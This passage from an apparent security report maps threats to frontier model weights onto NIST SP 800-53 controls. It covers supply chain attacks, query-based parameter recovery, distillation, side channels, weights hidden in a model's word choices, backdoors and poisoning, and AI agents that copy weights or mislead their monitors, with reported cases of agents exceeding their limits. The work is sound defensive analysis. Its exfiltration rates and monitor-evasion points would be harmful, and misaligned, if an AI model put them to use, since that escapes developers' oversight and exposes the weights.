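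4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this replica can open it. If anything differs, the broker releases nothing.

The challenge stops the bank from replaying evidence from an earlier launch, and the transport key stops it from passing the decryption key to a different machine. If the bank installs altered serving software that writes the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the broker does not release the decryption key.

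The developer can also withdraw access later, which surely stops future launches, but a replica that is already running has the weights in its memory. To stop that replica, the developer would have to build the serving software to check in with the broker regularly and shut down if the broker refuses access.

OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. Outsiders can verify less, because the public demonstration runs the broker and the replica as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite has 91 cases, all of which check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates. They skip the cryptographic verification of accelerators, so passing all 91 shows that a developer's code follows the specification but provides no information about its hardware.

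Help Net Security also reports the most serious limit, which is that the broker cannot distinguish a genuine chip's signature from one that an attacker made with a key extracted from that chip. Physical attacks are easiest in this setting because the bank has the machines in its own building and can take as long as it likes. The protocol makes theft by a customer much harder than a contract does, but a state that buys one of the approved servers may still be able to get the weights.

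### Drives, failed disks and returned chips

Media controls apply when weights leave the cluster in someone's hands. The high baseline includes all of the main ones:

- **MP-2 (access).** Only authorized people may handle the media that the organization names.
- **MP-3 (marking).** The organization labels media with handling instructions, and may exempt media that stay in controlled areas.
- **MP-4 (storage).** It keeps media in controlled areas until it sanitizes or destroys them.
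- **MP-5 (transport).** It protects media in transit, and keeps track of who has them.
- **MP-6 (sanitization).** It erases media before disposal, reuse or release, with a method as strong as the information is sensitive. The high baseline adds a record and verification of each case (MP-6(1)).
- **MP-7 (use).** It restricts or bans the types of media it names, and bans portable storage devices with no identifiable owner.

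At 1 gigabyte per second, copying the 1-terabyte file to a portable drive takes 17 minutes. MP-7 lets the developer decide which media to ban, so it could ban only devices that nobody owns and still let an engineer use their own drive. The developer should ban all portable storage on every machine that can read the weights and disable the ports.

Failed disks are easier to overlook. Suppose each of the example model's five hundred replicas keeps a copy of the weights on a local drive so that it can restart faster. If 2% of drives fail each year, technicians remove ten drives a year, and each one holds the whole model. A failed drive may not carry out an erase command even though a laboratory can still read its memory chips. Overwriting a working solid-state drive can also miss spare areas reserved for internal use. The manufacturer may want a failed drive back if it is under warranty.

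Encryption solves most of the problem of returning a failed drive under warranty if the key was never on the drive. Once the developer destroys the key, the drive holds only random-looking data. Under MP-6(1), staff should record the destruction of the key, including any escrowed copy, for each drive. A developer that cannot show where the key was should shred the drive and give up the warranty.

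NIST's usual examples of media are disks, tapes and paper, so a developer might not apply MP-6 to accelerators. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so there is little to erase. But its built-in signing key survives, and that key can still authenticate the chip as a genuine accelerator from the developer's cluster after it goes back to the manufacturer for repair. The developer should remove the chip's identity from the key service's approved list before the chip leaves the building.

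### Carrying weights between buildings

Thiergart and colleagues prescribe encrypted drives for transfers above a Weight Enclave's bandwidth limit and require that the drives travel "with appropriate physical safeguards." The March edition does not define these safeguards, so a developer has to work them out from the MP family.

The high baseline does not include MP-5(3), which requires an identified custodian during transport, but for the example model the developer could name two couriers for each trip and record each handover. The sending enclave encrypts the drive with a single-trip key that stays in a hardware module. After the drive arrives and staff check its seal and serial number, the key service releases the key to attested accelerators in the receiving enclave. If the drive never arrives, the developer destroys the key so that a thief cannot decrypt the weights.

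A thief could also copy the drive in transit and let it arrive on time, and would then need only the 32-byte key to read the copy. The developer should therefore destroy the key as soon as the receiving enclave has loaded the data and re-encrypted it under its own keys. If five sites exchanged updates through a central one every day, couriers would make ten trips a day, or 3,650 a year. At that volume, the developer should expect to lose a drive occasionally, and should practice destroying a key before a loss occurs.

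## Do supply chain controls reach what AI developers depend on?

AI developers get the chips that decrypt the weights, the drives that carry them and much of the code that reads them from outside sources. SP 800-53 covers the resulting risks in its supply chain risk management (SR) family, which NIST created for the fifth revision. Earlier, the catalog covered supply chain risk mainly through one control in the acquisition family, SA-12, and its enhancements. NIST moved these into SR along with the controls on tampering and counterfeit parts.

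### What the high baseline selects

FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* lists 27 controls and enhancements in the family. The high baseline includes 14 of them. Apart from SR-1, which covers policy, they are:

- **SR-2 (risk management plan).** The organization writes a plan for supply chain risks to the systems it names, and SR-2(1) has it set up a team to lead the work.
- **SR-3 (processes).** It finds and fixes weaknesses in its supply chain, using safeguards it chooses.
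- **SR-5 (acquisition methods).** It uses buying strategies and contract terms to reduce the risk.
- **SR-6 (supplier reviews).** It reviews the risks of each supplier as often as it decides to.
- **SR-8 (notification agreements).** It agrees with suppliers on how they will report a compromise.
- **SR-9 (tamper protection).** It runs a program against tampering, which SR-9(1) extends from design to disposal.
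- **SR-10 (inspection).** It inspects the components it names for tampering.
- **SR-11 (authenticity).** It keeps out counterfeit parts. SR-11(1) adds staff training and SR-11(2) adds control over parts awaiting repair or return to service.
- **SR-12 (disposal).** It disposes of components and documents by methods it chooses.

According to NIST's *SP 800-53B*, the moderate baseline includes all of these controls except SR-9 and SR-9(1), so a developer that rated its weights moderate would lose little here.

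Most of the 14 supply chain entries in the High baseline concern plans, agreements and reviews. NIST leaves out 13 others, including most of the checks on individual components. Among those left out, SR-4 requires a record of where a component came from and who has changed it, and SR-4(3) requires a check that the component is genuine and unaltered. Also omitted are SR-5(2), which requires an assessment before the organization selects, accepts or updates a component, and SR-3(3), which extends a contractor's security duties to its subcontractors.

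A developer could still choose these checks as its safeguards under SR-3. It could also write "annual supplier questionnaire" in the blank and comply.

NIST's guide to supply chain risk, SP 800-161, goes further. myctrl.tools' *SR — Supply Chain Risk Management* lists 18 SR entries from it, including SR-4, SR-3(3) and SR-13, a control that SP 800-53 lacks. SR-13 requires an inventory of direct suppliers that records what each one provides, which systems use it and how critical it is. Thiergart and colleagues include SR-13 in the SL5 Standard and follow SP 800-161 for most of their hardware controls, such as X-ray examination and electrical testing of critical components.

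### Who can enforce the controls

An asterisk marks a control outside the high baseline.

| Supplier | How it could expose weights | Main controls | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and fabs (chip factories) | A hidden flaw in a chip that handles decrypted weights | SR-9(1), SR-11, SA-4 (purchase contracts) | The designer, over its fab; large buyers, over the designer |
| Server assemblers | An altered circuit board or firmware | SR-10, SR-11, SR-4(3)* | The developer, by inspecting deliveries or changing assembler |
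| Cloud and colocation operators | Staff who can touch the machines | SA-9 (external services), PS-7 (outside personnel), SR-6 | The developer, by contract |
| Open-source packages | Malicious code inside a job that reads weights | SR-4(3)*, SR-5(2)* | The developer alone |
| Outside evaluators and contractors | Stolen accounts or copied files | PS-7, SR-6, SR-8 | The developer, by limiting access or ending the work |
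| Data vendors | Content that corrupts a model with access to sensitive systems | SR-4*, AC-4(15)* | The developer, by screening deliveries or changing vendor |
| Open-weight models used as components | A backdoor, or a file that runs code when opened | SR-4(3)*, SI-7 (integrity) | The developer alone |

SR-5, SR-6 and SR-8 work best when there is a purchase or a contract. A volunteer who maintains a free package usually has no contract with the developer, so the developer can only refuse to use the package.

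Developers do have a contract for their accelerators, but only a few companies design chips that can train a frontier model, so a developer that dislikes the terms has almost no alternative. It usually has no contract with the fab that makes the chips, and if it rents its cluster, it may have none with the chip designer either.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers "where feasible" (SR-3(1)) and other safeguards where there are too few suppliers. They also point to the Trusted Foundry program, a US government scheme for secure chip manufacturing, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

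The developer can inspect hardware itself. Under SR-5(2), Thiergart and colleagues have the developer test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that memory isolation works, attestation produces valid proofs and the chips reject unsigned firmware.

The chance that a random sample includes an altered chip depends on how many chips an attacker has altered. If 1% of the example cluster's 24,000 accelerators are altered, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. If only ten are altered, the chance falls to about 4%, and the developer would have to test about 6,200 chips to raise it to 95%. Sampling an altered chip helps only if the test can detect the alteration.

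A design flaw would be in every chip the developer sampled, but comparing the chips with each other would not reveal it, and the developer has no access to the full design to compare them with. FedRAMP's guidance on SR-3 has cloud providers document the custody of devices, including replacements, which helps against a swapped chip but not against a flawed design.

### From a security scanner to a data contractor

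LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that connects programs to AI services. It has 97 million downloads a month, according to The Next Web (2026). In March 2026, attackers used it to steal credentials from the organizations that installed it.

The attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. According to the blog post *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*, a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy on March 19 and changed its version labels to point to a malicious release. LiteLLM's automated release system ran Trivy without requiring a fixed version, so the attackers extracted the credentials LiteLLM used to publish its releases.

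On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public site where Python programmers download packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. The second version also included a file that ran the malicious code whenever any Python program started on the machine.

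Users could install LiteLLM without choosing to, because other packages depend on it. Those who had pinned an earlier version, so that their software installed exactly that one, were safe.

The total damage is uncertain. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, counts 434,000 exposed software pipelines. Corgea (2026), a security vendor, cautions that such counts reconstruct who was exposed and are not confirmed thefts, and that many of the organizations were probably exposed earlier through Trivy.

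One confirmed victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported the breach and named Anthropic as another customer. Meta then paused its work with Mercor, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). A customer can pressure a contractor this way because other companies also sell training data.

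SR-13 would have been little help to Mercor's customers, because their inventories of direct suppliers would list Mercor but not LiteLLM, which Mercor used, or Trivy, which LiteLLM used. Thiergart and colleagues ask for due diligence on fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, which in this case would be LiteLLM and Trivy.

### What the malicious package could have reached

The malicious code collected credentials, not weight files. But if an engineer at the example model's developer had installed it on a machine that launches training jobs, and that machine held a cloud credential with permission to read checkpoints, the attackers could have used the credential from their own computers. If the checkpoint storage also accepted requests from the internet, they could have downloaded the 1-terabyte file without using the developer's rate-limited link.

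The limit would not have stopped the credentials either, because passwords and tokens, like encryption keys, are small enough to send out in moments.

Several controls could have interrupted the attack:

| Stage | Control | In the high baseline? | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers replace the Trivy release | SR-4(3), genuine and unaltered | No | LiteLLM's system rejects a scanner that does not match the one it approved |
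| Attackers upload malicious LiteLLM versions | SR-4(3), genuine and unaltered | No | Users see that the package does not match the public source code |
| Users install them | SR-5(2), assessment before an update | No | Users test the new version or wait a few days |
| Malicious code sends credentials out | SC-7(5), block traffic by default | Yes | The network blocks the unfamiliar address |
| Users learn of the attack | SR-8, notification agreements | Yes | Little, because most users have no agreement with LiteLLM |

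Of the three SR controls in the table, only SR-8 is in the high baseline. The baseline's rules on approved software, CM-7(5) and SI-7(15), could also have stopped the installation if the developer had applied them to Python packages on that machine.

The reliable way to pin software is by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Pinning by version label can fail. Because the attackers moved Trivy's version labels, a system that requested a particular label could still have received the malicious release.

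A waiting period would have worked well in this case. A public advisory appeared on Openwall's security mailing list less than six hours after the first malicious upload (Openwall, 2026), so a developer that waited three days before installing any new version would have known to avoid the malicious one. But waiting also delays security fixes, so a developer would need an exception for urgent ones.

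### What a signature cannot show

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system, added security checks and began signing its container images (ready-to-run packages of the software). LiteLLM reports that on October 21, 2026, the rebuilt system "built, signed and published" another malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for running commands remotely.

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the file has changed since. This check cannot detect malicious code that was already in the file when it was signed, and in October the signature came from the genuine publisher's system.

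In November, LiteLLM switched to a signing method that does not use a stored key. This leaves no stored key for an attacker to steal, but an attacker who controls the release system could still use it to sign a malicious file.

Model files raise the same issue. Suppose the example developer speeds up its replicas with a draft model, a small model that guesses the next few words for the large one to check. The developer downloads an open-weight draft model and loads it on the machines that hold the 1-terabyte weights. If the file is in Pickle, a common format that can run code when a program opens it, a malicious version could take over the replica as soon as it is loaded. The developer should accept only formats that store nothing but numbers and should first open new files on a machine with no access to the weights.

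A model in a safe format can still contain a backdoor. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers ran the model as a coding agent, and it handed over a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. In another experiment, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, which would be 200 million parameters in a model with a trillion.

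A signature check would detect such a change if someone made it after the publisher signed the model, but not if the publisher made it or trained on data that caused it. A joint paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA, summarized by Help Net Security, recommends checking signatures before testing behavior and recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

Compression complicates the check because a 4-bit version of a model has a different hash from the original. Whoever compresses it has to sign the new file and record which original it came from. SR-4 could require that record, but a developer that follows only the high baseline doesn't have to keep one.

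*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the non-profit MITRE to choosing SP 800-53 controls for AI systems, reports that most organizations that acquire a large language model have little or no way to determine the risks of running it, and that vendors do not describe their training data well. A signature on the finished file gives the buyer no more information about that data.

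### Screening outside data

SR-4 covers "associated data" as well as systems and components, so a developer can use it to record where its training data came from. Provenance is only a partial check, since a trusted vendor may have collected text that an attacker planted on a public website. The security company Halborn (2026) suggests that leaked details of how OpenAI collects its data could help attackers plant such text more effectively.

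Poisoned training data can help an attacker steal weights when a model does security work. For example, an attacker could plant text that teaches a code-reviewing model to trust a certain package, then publish a malicious version of it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that coordinated attacks on software and training data could increase the damage.

The staging area that the SL5 Standard requires under AC-4 has to be physically separate from the developer's internal systems. Two enhancements, neither of them in the high baseline, cover the screening:

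- **AC-4(15)** has automated detectors look for poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) and other adversarial content. It applies to anything a model might take in, including code, images and configuration files.
- **AC-4(9)** has people review what the detectors flag or cannot classify. The developer may review all of it or a sample.

Suppose the developer collects a billion documents and the detectors flag one in a thousand. Twenty people, each reading 200 documents a day, would need a full working year to review the million flagged documents. The developer would probably review a sample, which can show how often the detectors raise false alarms but leaves most of the flagged documents unread.

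The larger weakness is that people see only what the detectors flag, so text that gets past the detectors faces no human check. An attacker may be able to practice on similar detectors first. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best available defenses are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries." They sensibly require developers to fund research on it, but an assessor cannot count that funding as a working safeguard. Until detection improves, the developer should assume that some hostile data gets through and limit what any model trained on it can reach.

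### Evidence from suppliers

A developer can answer part of the question from its own records by checking whether any machine with a path to the weights installed one of the three malicious LiteLLM versions. If none did, it should find out whether a rule prevented the installation or nobody happened to update that day.

The rest has to come from suppliers:

- **Packages.** The publisher provides a signed record of how it built each release, and an independent party builds the same source code and gets a file with the same hash. A mismatch would reveal code that an attacker inserted during the build. A match would not rule out malicious code in the source, so someone still has to review that.
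- **Chips.** The designer and assembler provide a custody record for each serial number, from the fab to the rack. An independent laboratory gets access to the design and compares it with chips that the developer picks at random.
- **Cloud operators.** The operator provides records of everyone who handled the machines, along with the results of tests in which a hired team tried to reach them.
- **Contractors and data vendors.** Each company lists its own suppliers, the credentials it holds for the developer's systems, and how many hours it took to notify customers of past compromises.

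Developers can realistically ask contractors and cloud operators for this now. They can pay for the independent builds of packages themselves, starting with the code that runs near the weights. Independent review of chip designs is much harder to get because the designs are among the designer's most valuable secrets, and one customer has little power to demand it. Several large buyers acting together, or a government that required it for its own purchases, would have a better chance. Without that review, a developer can show that it received the chips the designer meant to send, but not that the design is free of a backdoor.

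## Threats to weights that the catalog does not address

NIST has at least written controls for a backdoored chip, even if developers struggle to enforce them. Other threats to weights fit the catalog less well. A customer can learn part of a model from its answers, and an AI agent can misuse access that the developer gave it. For each of these threats, it helps to find the nearest control and ask why it falls short. There are three possible reasons:

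- **Missing control.** NIST has written nothing that covers the threat, so someone has to write a new control.
- **Omitted control.** The catalog has a suitable control, but the high baseline leaves it out. A developer can add it.
- **Blank parameter.** The high baseline includes the control, but the developer decides what it applies to. One sentence in the security plan can close the gap.

### What MITRE and NIST looked for

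In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel and colleagues start from the attacks in MITRE's ATLAS catalog and match each threat to SP 800-53 controls, separately for a system's environment, AI platform, models and data. They also describe the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

Kressel and colleagues list 100 controls for the security plans of AI systems and mark 15 of them as belonging to no baseline. The list omits three controls that matter a great deal for weights: two-person approval (AC-3(2)), service authentication (IA-9) and exfiltration prevention (SC-7(10)). One likely reason is that they write mainly for people who secure and assess systems that use AI, and they expect most organizations to acquire a large model instead of training one.

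Their entry for "model exposure", which includes theft of a trained model, recommends access controls, encryption and logging. It includes no control that monitors or limits outgoing traffic, although the related ATLAS attack is exfiltration through the inference API. They warn of a residual risk that information about a model may escape through authorized channels in routine use.

SP 800-239, NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centers, finds that the part of an AI data center that connects to the outside world faces greater risks than its counterpart in a high-performance computing system, because it handles requests from many users and exchanges data with external systems. The draft covers only the computing environment, not the building, power supply, supply chain or staff.

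NIST discusses model theft, distillation, side channels and insiders in a separate document, but it describes the defenses in general terms and does not match them to numbered controls. The catalog contains little about theft, so a developer that uses both documents has to match the threats to controls itself.

### Learning a model from its answers

A customer can sometimes recover some of a model's parameters through ordinary queries. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far by a large matrix to produce a score for every possible next token.

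Suppose the example model summarizes text in 10,000 numbers, h, and chooses among 100,000 tokens. Its final matrix, W, then has 100,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and the model computes a list of 100,000 scores, z = Wh. Every such list is a weighted sum of the same 10,000 columns of W, so a customer who collects slightly more than 10,000 complete lists can calculate the number of independent columns, which reveals the size of the summary. The same calculation recovers W itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

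*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can recover part of a commercial model's weights by querying it. The researchers recovered the final weight matrix of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in queries and estimated that doing the same for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers alerted them.

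In the example model, W holds 1 billion parameters, or 0.1% of the total. The method does not extend to the earlier layers, whose outputs customers never see, so an attacker gets useful information about the model's design but not a working copy.

The nearest control is AC-23, which requires an organization to detect unauthorized data mining and protect against it. NIST suggests limiting the number of queries and the types of response, which would both help. If a service returns only text, without scores, it is much harder to calculate weights from its responses. But no baseline includes AC-23, and NIST wrote it with databases in mind, so a developer that adds it should name the model as something to protect.

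Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its parameters. Someone sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to respond in the same way. The new model has its own weights, so no weight file leaves the developer's systems.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of the Chinese company DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Both claims come from the developers themselves, but NIST takes the threat seriously enough that its draft cites cases reported by Anthropic.

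Anthropic's figures come to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach in a few weeks. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the campaign would have collected about 64 gigabytes of text. A limit on outgoing data would not stop distillation, because the answers are what the developer sells and the example service sends out about 350 gigabytes a day.

AC-2(12), which covers monitoring accounts for atypical usage, is the closest control in the high baseline. It leaves "atypical" as a parameter for the developer to define, so the developer could write "logins at unusual hours" and never look at what customers ask. A better definition would include groups of accounts that send similar questions or share payment details, since each account may look normal by itself.

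NIST recommends logging users' queries and the model's responses, and using AI to screen prompts before the model answers them. Logging the example service's answers would add little to the 26 terabytes of host logs its training cluster produces each day. But a log of every customer's conversations is sensitive, so the developer has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

### Timing, power and traffic patterns

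A chip's power use, radio emissions and calculation time can vary with the data it processes. An attacker who measures them can sometimes infer that data, an accidental leak known as a side channel. In its draft, NIST warns that tenants who share accelerators may attack each other this way. It also lists credential leakage through side channels among the known weaknesses of baseboard management controllers, small processors that let administrators control servers remotely.

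Credentials and keys are a more realistic target than weights because they are much smaller. At an illustrative 100 bits per second, the example model's 1-terabyte file would take about 2,500 years to leak, while a 32-byte encryption key would take less than three seconds. A developer with limited money should therefore protect the devices that handle keys before shielding every rack of accelerators.

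Two controls outside the high baseline cover parts of this threat. PE-19 requires protection against leakage through electromagnetic signals, and SC-8(4) requires an organization to hide patterns in its communications, such as how often and how much it sends. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified settings. The SL5 Standard, which includes shielded rooms, is an exception.

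Neither PE-19 nor SC-8(4) clearly covers power measurements or the timing of a calculation. The nearest control is SC-4, which requires a system to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. SC-4 is in the high baseline and has no organization-defined parameters. It suits another problem in NIST's draft, accelerator memory that still holds one tenant's data when the next tenant starts work.

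NIST's discussion of SC-4 focuses on information that earlier users leave in shared resources, and it excludes channels in which someone deliberately manipulates a shared resource. SC-4 also does not help against a technician who measures the power drawn through a cable. The catalog therefore lacks a control for timing and power side channels. A developer can avoid much of the risk from other tenants by not sharing the chips that hold its weights.

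### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder could hide data in a model's choice of words, and comparing the bytes that leave the service with the tokens it generated would not catch this. Where two words are about equally likely to come next, choosing one could stand for a 0 and the other for a 1. The answer would read normally and have the expected length.

Suppose a thief hides one bit of the weights in each output token. The example's five hundred replicas produce a million tokens per second, which could carry all 8 trillion bits in about 93 days. But the thief receives only the answers sent to accounts they control. If those accounts receive 1% of the service's output, the theft takes about 25 years, or half that for a 4-bit copy. This kind of theft is slow for a large model on a busy service, but much faster for a small one.

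SC-31, covert channel analysis, requires organizations to identify parts of their communications that could carry hidden data and estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. According to NIST's guidance, the analysis is meaningful for systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks. A serving cluster with secret weights is similar, even if no export rule applies to it.

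SC-31 is also missing from every baseline, as CSF Tools' *SC-31* shows. It requires only an estimate of covert channel bandwidth. The enhancement SC-31(2) adds the requirement to reduce that bandwidth to a set value.

A developer could reduce the risk of weights leaking through data hidden in a model's answers by having a separate machine regenerate a sample of the answers with the same random numbers and compare the words. Hidden data would show up as unexplained differences, although small variations between chips could cause some too. The developer could also limit how much output any one customer receives. NIST's draft mentions rate-limited gateways for some high-security data centers but gives no rates.

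### Tampering that plants hidden behavior

An intruder may want to plant a backdoor in a model rather than copy it. How well the catalog addresses this threat depends on when the intruder alters the model.

SI-7 is the right control if the intruder replaces a finished weight file. It requires tools that detect unauthorized changes to the software, firmware and information that the organization lists. The high baseline includes SI-7, so the gap is that the list is blank until the organization fills it in. A developer that lists "all model weights and checkpoints" has to record a signed hash of each file, and its replicas can then reject any file that does not match.

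A check on the stored file does not detect changes to the copy in an accelerator's memory. NIST cites research showing that attackers can damage a model's accuracy on a GPU with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. Lowering accuracy is easier than adding a specific hidden behavior, but the research shows that the copy in memory can change while the file stays the same. SI-7(1), also in the high baseline, lets the developer choose when to run integrity checks, so the developer can require them while a replica is running.

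Some mismatches will be accidental. NIST's draft describes silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, and notes that many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests. A developer should therefore test the hardware before treating a changed value as an attack.

Integrity checks do not help if the attacker corrupts the training data or the training code before the developer signs the model. Kressel and colleagues recommend only one control for "model poisoning", SR-3, which covers supply chain processes. They say that such attacks may go undetected even with vigilant monitoring and testing.

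The catalog lacks a control for finding behavior in a trained model that appears only under a secret trigger, because its testing controls were not designed for that search. Writing one would be difficult. NIST could require a developer to test for hidden behavior, but an assessor would have no reliable test to check the developer's testing against.

### When the AI system is the source

The catalog was written mostly with outside attackers and dishonest employees in mind. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent causes harm without anyone telling it to.

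The agencies call this an "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence and is unrelated to the SI control family. The National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. A control incident requires an agent to take significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that compromise limits the operator set. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

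According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should pay particular attention to channels for copying model weights or running a model without monitoring. Each makes the other worse, because a copy running on unmonitored machines is outside the developer's safeguards.

The number of reported cases suggests the agencies are right to prepare. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by AI agents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the actions reached an outside party. The victims the piece names, such as Hugging Face, are outside organizations whose systems the agents reached, so the cases show agents exceeding their limits but not copying weights.

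Much of the catalog still works against an AI agent that tries to copy weights on its own initiative, because access controls do not depend on motive. A program without permission to read the weights cannot open the file, whether it is following a thief's instructions or its own plan. The controls that matter most for an agent with broader access, IA-9 and SC-7(10), are in the catalog but not in the high baseline, so the gap in protection against copying comes mainly from controls the baseline omits.

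Kressel and colleagues recommend least privilege, separation of duties and human approval of all actions for AI components that have more access than they need. An agent that performs thousands of steps a day would be of little use if a person had to approve each one. In its draft, NIST asks for human approval only of critical actions, which is more practical. A developer should count any movement of raw weights as critical.

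The catalog is less useful when the agent may be working against the people and software monitoring it. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They also want operators to test their monitors with simulated attacks and to treat an agent's output as potentially containing an attack on the monitor. AU-9 protects logs from tampering, but no control requires a developer to check whether a monitored model can mislead its monitor.

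A NIST workshop in May 2026 reached a similar conclusion about detection. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may miss changes in a model's behavior or unauthorized actions by agents. Isolating one computer may also fail to contain an agent with access to several connected services. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its incident-response guide, SP 800-61, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

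In a survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked fifth among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security the study of how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them. Several coauthors work for a company that sells AI security testing and could benefit from the paper's recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

The October practices have some problems of their own when a developer applies them to weights:

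- **Cause.** The agencies treat an agent that follows a planted instruction or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so its actions do not count as a control incident. The developer loses the weights either way and may not know the cause for days. It should use the same shutdown procedure for both.
- **Accounts and credentials.** TechRadar's author objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software that runs it, the host and the network, but not the credentials an agent uses. For weights this is a serious omission, because the logs of the key service and the storage system are evidence that the agent did not write.
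- **Extra copies.** The agencies advise preserving weights and checkpoints as far as an investigation requires. The developer should keep them under the same keys and access rules as the originals, or the investigation will create another target.

The agencies link the practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not to SP 800-53, so a developer using the high baseline has to work out for itself which numbered controls each practice affects.

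### Reading the existing controls generously

Defenders of the catalog can reply that its broad controls already cover most of these threats. SC-7 covers traffic at the system boundary. SI-4 lets an organization set its own monitoring objectives, so a developer could include detecting attempts to recover the model through queries. SC-31 covers covert channels, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-31 Mappings* lists it as a protection against one method of sending stolen data out over an encrypted connection.

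This reply is stronger for some threats than for others:

| Threat | Nearest control | Kind of gap | Does a generous reading close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering parameters through queries | AC-23 | Omitted control | Yes, if the developer counts the model as data to protect |
| Distillation | AC-2(12) | Blank parameter | Partly; many ordinary-looking accounts may still escape notice |
| Leakage through radio signals or traffic patterns | PE-19, SC-8(4) | Omitted controls | No; SC-7 and SI-4 do not hide either one |
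| Leakage through timing or power use | SC-4 | Missing control | Partly, where tenants share a chip |
| Weights hidden in permitted answers | SC-31 | Omitted control | Yes for measuring the channel; SC-31(2) is needed to narrow it |
| Altered weight files | SI-7 | Blank parameter | Yes |
| Hidden behavior learned in training | SR-3 | Missing control | No; checking suppliers does not test the model |
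| AI agent copying weights | AC-6, IA-9 | Omitted control (IA-9) | Mostly, because the controls apply to any program |
| AI agent misleading its monitors | AU-9 | Missing control | No; protecting the logs does not make the monitor's judgment reliable |

The reply defends the full catalog better than it defends the high baseline. One of its main examples, SC-31 (covert channel analysis), is not in the baseline, so a developer that adopts the baseline unchanged does not have to do that analysis. SC-7 (boundary protection) and SI-4 (system monitoring) are in the baseline, but a developer can comply with a narrow reading of them. A broad reading protects the weights only if the developer commits to it in writing or an overlay sets the control parameters for all developers.

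## What assessment and continuous monitoring can prove

When a developer writes "all model weights and checkpoints" into its security plan, someone still has to check that it follows the plan. NIST's procedures for checking are in SP 800-53A, the companion to the catalog. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the draft of the current edition, came with a warning that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork." An assessor is supposed to find out how far each control is "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome."

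SP 800-53A gives assessors three methods: examining documents, settings and records; interviewing the people who run the system; and testing safeguards by using them and comparing the results with what was expected. NIST's previous edition, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, states that organizations are not expected to use every method on every control and can choose the cheapest mix that gives enough confidence. A company can therefore report that it assessed a control when the assessor only read a policy.

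### Least privilege on a checkpoint store

Suppose an assessor checks AC-6, least privilege, on the storage system that holds the example model's fifty checkpoints. The security plan lets ten interpretability researchers and a few service accounts read the files directly. AC-6 applies to programs as well as people, so the assessor has to look at both.

**Examine.** The assessor asks for the storage system's actual permission list, because the policy shows only who should have access. AT&T's *Apx M14 Access Control High Impact* (2018), a contractor's assessment form, lists account management records to compare it with: active accounts, recent departures, recently disabled accounts and last login dates. Here the permission list has fourteen researchers, four of whom changed teams months ago but still have access. The high baseline requires a regular review of privileges (AC-6(7)), so the assessor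 also asks when the last one took place.

In an interview, an on-call engineer explains that when a job fails at night, the team logs in through a shared emergency account that can read everything. That account looked like any other service account on the permission list.

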